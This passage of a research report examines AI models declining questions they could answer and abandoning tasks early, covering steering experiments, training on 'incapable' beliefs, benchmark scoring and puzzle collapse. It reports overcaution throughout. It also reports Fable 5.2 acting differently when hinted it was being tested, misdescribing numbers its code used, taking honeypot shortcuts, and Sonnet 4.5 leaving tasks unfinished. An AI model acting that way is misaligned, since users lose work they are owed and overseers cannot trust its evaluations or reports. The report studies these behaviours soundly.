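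GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first round. In the second, it declined to answer 56.6%, got 13.4% wrong and 30.0% right. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, only slightly better than in the first round. If it gave the same answers to those questions in both rounds, it got about 60% of the declined questions right in the first. This estimate is approximate because its preferred option changed on some questions.

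A loss of almost 34 points is large, but the prompt encouraged GPT-4o to decline. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o may have declined partly because of uncertainty about the questions rather than about its own knowledge.

Confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of whether a model would decline to answer than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. A ten-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. Even so, GPT-4o used its confidence poorly. On another set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had declined the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest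 should have been well above 69%.

To test whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline a question, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, another open Google model. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where it preferred one only weakly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations while it worked on 500 other questions.

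| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Score, counting declined questions as wrong | 19.8% | 49.9% |

The last row is the share of questions attempted multiplied by the accuracy on those questions. The same model scored about 30 points higher on the same questions when pushed towards high confidence. About half of the extra answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With no push, the model declined 28.2% of the questions.

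This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls declining, but weaker evidence that the signal is an estimate of ability. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the model's preference for an answer and its preference for abstaining, so it pushes the model towards or away from the fifth option by design, whatever else it changes. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for 67% of the effect and a change in the rule for declining accounts for 26%. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the fifth option, which is very close to the outcome they are trying to explain.

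In the final part of the study, models had explicit rules, such as to answer only if more than 50% confident. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it declined half the time was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only 46%, so if told to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, it would still decline slightly more than half of the questions on which it was 80% sure. The prompt again made declining attractive, because the fifth option now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

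How a model responds to such rules depends heavily on their wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then paraphrased the prompt 20 times, and with 13 of the new versions, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A low or high abstention rate in an evaluation may therefore be due to the wording of the prompt.

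Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its first-round answer and asked how confident it was. This stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models they analysed, it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. This is only a correlation, but if the link is causal, a fairly inaccurate self-assessment helps determine which questions a model declines, including some it could answer.

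### Training a model to react as if it were incapable

Those experiments involved changing a model's activations or telling it when to decline. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attempt to change what a model believes about itself by training it on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to changing only the belief.

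Wu and colleagues started from psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's account, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. The researchers trained models only on the immediate thoughts. If a model learned the belief and not just the wording, its responses about coping, memory and explanation should change too.

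The training data covered six beliefs in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The researchers made 343 combinations from 173 everyday situations and ten questions, such as "What went through your mind?". GPT-4o wrote a neutral reply to each combination and one reply for each belief, except that "lovable" had only 342 replies. Only the replies differed between beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

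For each belief, the researchers trained an *adapter* for each of ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They then gave each model a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians, each with one reply for each belief. They took the reply to which the model gave the highest probability per word fragment as its choice.

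On the parts of the questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, from a starting share of 16.7%. Adapters trained on the neutral replies didn't produce the shift, and removing questions that resembled the training data barely changed it. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its training, it picked the trained belief about half the time, rather than the third expected if only tone mattered, so the shift wasn't just a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness.

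The researchers then added an "I don't know" option to 817 multiple-choice factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the probability the model gave that option. They had predicted that the incapable–capable pair would show the largest difference. The main tests covered five sets of adapters: three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B with different random seeds, and one each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

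| Adapters | Extra "I don't know" in the incapable version, all questions | "I don't know" where both versions were right: incapable / capable | Accuracy without the option: incapable / capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | +6.8 points | 9.8% / 3.1% | 54.5% / 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | +7.1 points | 12.1% / 4.4% | 52.0% / 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | +8.7 points | 12.9% / 3.7% | 53.9% / 53.2% |
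| Qwen3-8B | +15.8 points | 20.3% / 3.6% | 62.7% / 60.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +11.9 points | 14.7% / 3.6% | 63.4% / 65.2% |

Without the "I don't know" option, the two versions were about equally accurate, with differences between −1.8 and +2.2 points (last column). The training had therefore not removed knowledge or made the models noticeably worse at using it on this test. It had changed how readily they chose "I don't know". Even on the questions that both versions got right, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it.

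The wording of the training replies doesn't explain the difference. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", but the worthless–worthy pair had a smaller effect in every set. The other two pairs moved the option by at most 3.2 points in Llama and Qwen. They moved it by 7.4 and 6.2 points in Gemma, so the effect was less specific to competence in that model.

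### How large the loss would be

These figures are probabilities, and the models generated no text, so they don't translate directly into lost points. Suppose the Qwen3-8B versions picked options at random in line with their probabilities. Both got 461 of the 817 questions (56%) right when "I don't know" wasn't an option. On those questions, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 16.7 points more probability, so it would lose at most about 0.56 × 16.7 ≈ 9 points of its total score. The same calculation for the first Llama run gives about 3 points. If the models always chose their most probable option, the loss could be much smaller, because an option with an average probability of 20% often won't be the most probable one.

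Each comparison is between two trained versions of a model, neither of which is the original. Part of the gap may come from the capable version being less likely than usual to say "I don't know", so the loss relative to an ordinary model could be smaller than the gap in the table. In another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was only 4.8 points.

### Giving up and low confidence

Other behaviour changed with negative beliefs in general, not just beliefs about capability. On hard problems, the incapable versions were 9.4 to 20.9 points more likely to give up than the capable ones, and the worthless versions were 10.2 to 14.4 points more likely to give up than the worthy ones. The worthless–worthy pair had the larger effect in all three Llama runs. When told that an answer to a maths problem was wrong, incapable versions were 9.2 to 13.9 points more likely than capable ones to stop instead of trying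 again. The difference between worthless and worthy versions was nearly as large in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen3-8B. These tasks also compared the probabilities of prewritten replies, so they don't show how long a model would keep working.

In Qwen3-8B, the incapable version's stated confidence was 1.5 points lower than the capable version's on a scale from 1 to 9, and the worthless version's was 1.4 points lower than the worthy version's. But the incapable and capable versions differed by 15.8 points in how readily they chose "I don't know", while the worthless and worthy versions differed by only 0.8. If low confidence alone caused the model to decline, these two gaps should have been similar. The training may instead have taught the model to respond as an incapable person would, which often means saying "I don't know". That would still count as a belief under this report's definition,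 because the pattern affects behaviour well beyond the training data. It is less clear that the model has lowered its estimate of whether it can answer a particular question.

The incapable versions were 4.2 to 10.9 points less accurate than the capable ones on questions about social situations told in the first person, which is one hint that their work was worse. All three negative beliefs lowered accuracy on this test, probably because a model with a poor view of itself misjudges how others would act. On 200 general-knowledge questions, the capable and incapable versions differed by at most 1.5 points in Llama and Gemma, but by 4 points in Qwen3-8B.

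### Beliefs given in a prompt

Giving four models the beliefs in a prompt, without training, also reproduced the trained effect in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The prompts used a single sentence, a longer description of a person, or that description with example replies. They did not reproduce the effect in Qwen3-8B for saying "I don't know" or for stopping after a wrong answer. Training had raised that model's rate of "I don't know" answers by 15.8 points, but the prompts raised it by at most 2.2.

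Prompts often affected giving up more than training did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a one-sentence prompt produced a gap of 33.5 points between the incapable and capable versions, compared with 13.0 points from training. The prompt's effect may come from a real change in belief, or the model may simply be acting out the character in the prompt. Other studies of persona prompts have the same problem.

### Applying the results to deployed models

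Wu and colleagues used conditions that favour an effect. They trained each adapter only on replies from a single belief, while developers train their assistants on mixed material. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing some replies with neutral ones weakened the trained belief, and replacing them with replies from another negative belief weakened it more. They also told the model during training that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift on the questionnaire fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

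The models used for the factual questions were also small. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took only the questionnaire. Its shift there was the largest of the ten, so nothing suggests that size alone protects a model from acquiring such a belief. It is unknown whether a large model that acquired the belief would decline more questions.

A developer is unlikely to train an assistant on hundreds of replies that express incompetence. Training that rewards modesty or discourages made-up answers might have a similar but weaker effect, but Wu and colleagues didn't test either. They recommend checking first-person training data for the beliefs it expresses and testing the resulting models on tasks the data didn't cover.

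The clearest evidence of large losses in models that people use is GPT-4o's drop from 63.7% to 30.0%, under a prompt that both allowed it to decline and urged caution. Under the same prompt, the open model Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, so few that Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Researchers therefore have to measure the tendency to decline answerable questions separately for each model and prompt.

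## How scoring rules turn declined answers into lower scores

How a declined answer affects a model's score depends on the test's scoring rule. On a test that counts only right answers, declining can never raise the score, and the model loses a point whenever it would have been right. If the test deducts points for wrong answers, declining may leave the score unchanged or raise it.

### When answering pays

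Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be before it answers. The evaluator picks a threshold t, at least 0 and below 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

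p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0 at t = 0, 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, use 3.)

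In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model that was free to decline got 60 right and 20 wrong and declined 20. When it had to answer everything, it got 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score when free to decline | Score when required to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 70 − 90 = −20 |

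The model's answers are the same in every row. Declining costs it ten points under the first rule, nothing under the second, and gains it 20 points under the third. The second rule produces a tie because the model was right on half of the questions it had declined, which is exactly the threshold. In general,

points gained by answering = number of questions declined × (accuracy on them − t)/(1 − t).

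An average can hide individual mistakes, though. Suppose the model was certain of ten of its 20 declined questions and had no idea about the other ten. At t = 0.75, declining all 20 was better than answering all 20, but the model should have answered the ten it knew, which would have raised its score from 0 to 70 − 60 = 10.

Most capability tests give no credit for "I don't know". This was true of nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software bugs). On those tests a wrong answer scores no lower than a declined one, so a model should always guess, however unsure it is.

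### Tests that count wrong answers separately

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, was an early test that separated wrong answers from declined ones. It has 4,326 short factual questions, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its designers suggested deducting points for wrong answers, but many developers reported only accuracy. The table below includes the full results from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, the two models compared earlier.

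AA-Omniscience is a newer and harder test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models work without tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The main score is

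100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/all questions,

so a wrong answer costs one point, as at t = 0.5. Partly right answers count as zero.

When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%, even though they were prompted to be cautious. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

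The best models now score much higher. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could answer, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

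The table below applies three penalties to both pairs of models. The AA-Omniscience rows are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
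| AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

In both pairs, the model that declines less often scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty and lower when each one loses a point. The ranking reverses at a penalty of just 0.04 points for the SimpleQA pair and about 0.54 for the AA-Omniscience pair. These calculations hold the answers fixed, but a model might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty.

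gpt-5-thinking-mini needed to be right on only about 4% of the questions it had declined to overtake o4-mini on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report that it did so once the prompt stated the scoring rule. Nobody has published the same check for Gemini 4 Carbon. If it got a quarter of its remaining questions right, it would match Claude Fable 5.1's current accuracy, although Fable might also gain from having to answer.

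Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, is a more extreme case. It has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Its net score is at most 46, because it is not among the top three on that measure. Argon therefore got at most about half of the questions right, and declined or only partly answered roughly half or more. An evaluator who saw only its accuracy could not tell how much of the shortfall came from ignorance and how much from caution.

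The prompt may also make models more cautious than the scoring rule justifies. It advises them to answer only if "confident", but under the rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will decline many questions it would have done better to answer.

### What frontier models lose by declining

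*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports results for four leading models of late 2025 on the full SimpleQA set, both with only the question in the prompt and with an added instruction never to decline. The last column below is calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Right, question only | Right, told never to decline | Declined, question only |
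|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 33% |

Declining lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point for three of the models, and by nine for Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus's other answers stayed the same, then in the other condition it was right on about 27% of the questions it had declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer, so most of its doubts were justified. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, declining improved its score. It scored 7 when it was free to decline, and would have scored 46 − 54 = −8 in the other condition if it answered every question.

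Stating a penalty of one point also improved all four models' scores under that penalty. Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22, for example. The models declined more as the stated penalty increased, but they still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better to decline everything.

Small open models can err in the other direction. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions, using the *Nature* paper's wording of the rule. At t = 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the option to abstain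 rather than to the threshold.

OLMo 3 7B, one of the four, declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5 with the extra line. When told never to decline, it got 32% of those 483 right, so the line would have lowered its score on an ordinary accuracy test by about 31 points.

Declining so often also lowered the models' scores under the penalty described in the prompt. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and counted the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. At t = 0.5, this method counted answers to 46% of questions, with 71% accuracy, and scored about 13 points higher than the models did when deciding for themselves whether to answer. In that case, they answered 7% of questions with 82% accuracy. However, the calibration used known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated on one trivia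 set and tested on another, the advantage held in only one direction.

### Training models to admit ignorance

To measure the side effects of training models to admit ignorance, *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced the *over-conservativeness score*, which captures how far a trained model declines questions that it could originally answer. A *prudence score* captures how well the model declines questions it can't answer. The two combine into

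honesty score = ½ × (prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)).

A model that declines everything scores 1 on both measures and a model that never declines scores 0 on both, but each gets an honesty score of 0.5. Training therefore improves the honesty score only if it makes the model more selective about what it declines.

In a recent study by Moon, training made a model far too cautious. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and answering was the correct response in only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9. When tested at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. It declined 94–95% even of the questions that the original model got right and had an estimated chance above 75% of getting right.

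The model kept its knowledge after the training. When told never to decline, it was 1.5 points more accurate than the original model, and when the prompt stated no rule, it declined slightly less often than the original. The excess caution was also easy to undo. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions answered at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to over 93%.

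Other versions of the training did less damage. A model trained on four thresholds instead of two answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. This pattern was more sensible, but at 0.75 the model still did no better than declining everything. With Qwen2.5-7B, the original two-threshold training raised the average score per question at 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.09. Each result comes from a single training run. Moon also cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with an option to decline could produce a model that always declined.

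Training models to admit ignorance can therefore make them decline questions they can answer, though the number depends heavily on the training examples and the test prompt. There is less evidence for deployed models. Claude Opus 4.5's nine-point gap is consistent with this side effect, but the SimpleQA comparison doesn't show what in its training made it more cautious than the other three.

### What evaluators should publish

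The attempt rate, the accuracy on attempted questions, and the accuracy when an answer is required together show the effect of declining. For the model in the 100-question example, these are 80%, 75% and 70%.

The first two figures are enough to recalculate the score under any penalty. If each error subtracted two points, the model in the example, with 60 right and 20 wrong, would score 60 − 40 = 20. The third figure, which shows the points lost to declining, requires a second run in which the prompt tells the model to give its best guess.

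Leaving out any of the three can mislead. In an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. With only about a billion parameters, it is unlikely to know the answers to most expert questions, so it probably got this rate by declining nearly all of them.

Without the third figure, it can be impossible to tell overconfidence from underconfidence. Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were sure they could solve. He then changed the terms and numbers, translated the instructions, and had experts check that the new versions were still feasible. When allowed to mark problems as infeasible, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the new versions, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale concludes that memorised solutions had made the models overconfident about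 the originals. But the models may instead have underestimated themselves on the new versions, and he couldn't tell which because he didn't require them to attempt those problems.

Evaluators should also publish the prompt and their definition of a declined answer. For one model in Moon's study, a grading model counted 20% of replies as declined, while a simpler rule that looked for an explicit statement in the first sentence counted 1%.

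### Capability tests and reliability tests

A capability test should show what a model can do, so it should require an answer and deduct nothing for errors. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous chemical. If the model declines 20 questions but would get half of them right when pressed, a determined user can get those ten answers. A score that treats the 20 as failures understates the risk, and so does one that rewards the model for declining. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should also subtract the points expected from guessing.

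A reliability test should show what happens to people who act on the model's answers. A nurse who asks about a dose is better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong number. Such a test should let the model decline, and the penalty for an error should reflect the harm it would do. The prompt should also state the scoring rule, since a model can't take an unstated penalty into account. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that there is a case for leaving the rule out of some tests, because real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

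Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties for wrong answers to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because developers train towards the scores that leaderboards display. This would reduce the pressure to guess, but a leaderboard that showed only the penalised score would mix a model's skill at fixing bugs with its willingness to try. Under their proposal, the same questions can also be run with no penalty (t = 0) and an instruction to guess, which would give a separate measure of capability.

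According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the company's general Intelligence Index, alongside tests of coding and scientific work. How readily a model says "I don't know" can therefore affect its rank on an index that many readers take as a measure of ability.

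## When a model stops early because it thinks a task is impossible

Long tasks rarely include an "I don't know" option. The model works until it submits a result or writes that it can't go further, and the evaluator records a pass or a failure. If the model wrongly decides that the task is impossible, it stops and fails, and the evaluator concludes that the task was beyond the model's ability.

The mistake can also reinforce itself, because many agents keep notes for later sessions. An agent that reads in its notes that a bug has no fix has a reason to stop sooner. The record of earlier results had a similar effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment.

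The cost of stopping early works like the cost of declining a question:

points lost = share of runs stopped early × share of those runs that would have succeeded with the rest of the budget.

Suppose a coding agent gives up on 30 of 200 tasks. The evaluator tells it to carry on from where it stopped, and it solves 6 of the 30. Giving up had therefore lowered its score by three percentage points. On the other 24 tasks, giving up did not affect the score and saved computing time. The evaluator should resume the stopped runs rather than start new ones, because a fresh attempt might succeed through luck alone.

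A model may stop with budget left because it has given up or because it wrongly thinks it has fixed the bug. Most measured models overrate themselves, so many short runs probably end in a false claim of success. The evaluator has to read how each run ended to know which happened.

### A calculator within reach

Goodhart Labs, a group that tests whether AI agents cheat, found a possible case of giving up in Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in late 2026. According to the news site Gigazine, the group gave the model mental arithmetic problems and, in some runs, a working calculator. The model stopped within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with the calculator and in 6 of 19 without it. It worked for an average of 3.9 minutes with the calculator and 12.3 minutes without it. On easier problems, the calculator made no clear difference.

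Early stops made up 71% of runs against 32%. If the calculator had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4.4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If one of the 12 early stops had lasted a little over three minutes, that probability would be 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 62 percentage points, so the effect could be very large or trivial. If the researchers chose the three-minute cut-off after seeing the data, the true probability is higher than 4.4%.

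The averages also show that, among runs longer than three minutes, the model worked for less time when it had the calculator. Without it, the six early stops took at most 18 minutes in total, so the other 13 runs averaged at least 16 minutes. With it, the five longer runs averaged at most about 13 minutes. One or two unusual runs among those five could account for the difference.

The calculator may have lowered the model's estimate of its chances. A problem that plainly calls for a calculator may look hopeless without one, so a model that takes "mental" to rule the calculator out may give up. The result on easier problems fits this explanation, since the model would have had little reason to doubt itself there. But easy problems also take little time, so any difference would be harder to detect.

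Suspicion of a test is at least as plausible an explanation. A calculator next to a mental arithmetic problem looks like a *honeypot*, a test environment with an obvious way to cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Goodhart Labs researcher peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in a different honeypot, where it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The line didn't make the task easier or harder, so a hint about testing can change what Fable 5.2 does without obviously changing what it thinks it can do. The post covers a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

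Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. This is a second reason to take suspicion seriously, because a model that suspects a trap may end the run quickly to stay out of trouble, even if it is good at arithmetic.

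A third possibility is that the model finished quickly because it used the calculator without saying so. The early stops support the first explanation only if the model ended those runs without giving an answer or using the calculator. Its own account of why it stopped isn't enough to show this, because a model can misdescribe its work. In some runs that peralice examined, the numbers Fable 5.2 said its solution used differed slightly from those in its code.

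An evaluator could test the first explanation more directly by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before it starts, with and without the calculator present. If the estimate stays the same and the working time still falls, low self-assessment is probably not the cause. The evaluator can also tell the model to resume, to find out whether it would have got more answers right had it kept working.

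### Puzzles with very long solutions

A well-known dispute in 2025 was over whether models failed long puzzles because they could not solve them or because they stopped before writing out the full solutions. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four kinds of puzzle, which they made harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

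The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

The reasoning models used more *tokens* (the word fragments in which models read and write) as the puzzles got harder, up to a point. As they approached that collapse, they used fewer, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason. One would also expect it from a model that judges a puzzle hopeless and stops trying.

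Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen attributes much of the collapse to the test, which required models to list every move. The models sometimes recognised that the list would be too long and cut it short, and Lawsen takes this as evidence that they have some awareness of their own limits.

Some arithmetic shows how much this explanation can account for. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table uses illustrative figures of ten tokens to write each move and a 99.9% chance that the model gets it right.

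| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which was too few to list the moves for 15 disks. The ten-disk solution would have fitted easily, so failures there need another explanation. The models may have made small slips, since a single wrong move spoils the whole list, or they may have given up. On these assumptions, a model that refused to write out the ten-disk solution would lose a 36% chance of success. Refusing at 12 disks or more would be sound judgement, because the model would lose almost nothing.

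Some direct evidence that models give up comes from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a puzzle with more than a thousand moves. The model decided early that it could not work through them all by hand, then looked for a shortcut and didn't find one. Goedecke argued that beyond a certain length, the test no longer measured whether a model could follow the steps, because the model had stopped trying to.

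Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and in preliminary tests several did this well. They evidently knew the method, but a Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing one is a different skill from carrying out a thousand steps without a slip. Apple's researchers had also found that putting the method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. That result rules out ignorance of the method as the main cause, but it is consistent with both slips and giving up.

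*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rerun by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, came closer to separating these explanations. The researchers had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be very long. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. If giving up had been the whole explanation, the smaller steps should have removed most of the failures.

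Apple's river puzzle test mistakenly included cases with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. A model that stopped and correctly said so would have scored zero. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

So the collapse had several causes, and doubt about the task was probably one of them for the longest lists. Nobody made the same models continue from where they gave up, so the number of points lost to doubt is unknown. All these models date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may respond differently to a long list of moves.

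### Misjudging the remaining room

A model can also stop early because it is wrong about its resources. Every model has a *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and a long coding session can fill it. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked this limit and changed its behaviour as the window filled. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was almost out of room, even when it had plenty left, which Cognition calls "context anxiety".

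The underlying error was that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave these wrong estimates very precisely. If it has 50,000 tokens left but estimates 5,000, summarising its progress and submitting a quick fix is sensible given that estimate. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to run several tool calls at once, which used up the context window faster and brought the problem on earlier.

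Instructions helped only partly. A prompt at the start of the session did not stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition had to repeat the reminder at the end of the prompt. The engineers got better results by switching to a version of the model with a one-million-token window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as though it had ample room and stopped taking shortcuts.

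This is close to the experiment needed to answer the question. The model had the same usable room as before, and the main change was how much room it believed it had. Unlike a "keep going" prompt, the larger window included no instruction to try harder. Switching it on may still have changed something else about how the model ran.

Cognition didn't publish the number of tasks affected or the scores with and without the larger window. The new Devin scored 12% higher on the company's tests, but that figure reflects both a new model and a rebuilt agent. The account comes from engineers who were fixing a product, so it is good evidence that the behaviour occurred but weak evidence of how large its effect was. The false belief also concerned the remaining budget rather than the model's ability. A model can be sure it knows how to fix a bug and still think it has too little budget left to do it.

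Anthropic's engineers later described the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5. They worked around it by clearing the context and having the model start again with notes on the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't show the behavior, so it didn't need the workaround. An evaluator who tested only Sonnet 4.5 might have concluded that early stopping was a general weakness of such agents.

### Long multiplication

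Ben Miller's long multiplication test shows the largest gap between what models said they could do and what they did. By default, they solved 4 of 12 problems. When Miller told them to attempt everything and check their work twice, they solved all 12. Their stated confidence stayed below 1% throughout.

Taken at face value, that is an extreme underestimate. If each problem had a 1% chance of success, the probability of solving 12 in a row would be 10⁻²⁴. The gap between 4 and 12 is also too large to attribute to luck. If the 24 attempts were independent, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.1% that a gap at least this large would arise by chance.

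That calculation assumes a cleaner experiment than Miller's. He discarded outliers, and with only 12 problems in each condition, dropping a few runs can change the result a lot. He also used chat interfaces, which can add hidden instructions or give the model tools, so a tester can't be sure that two sessions ran under the same conditions.

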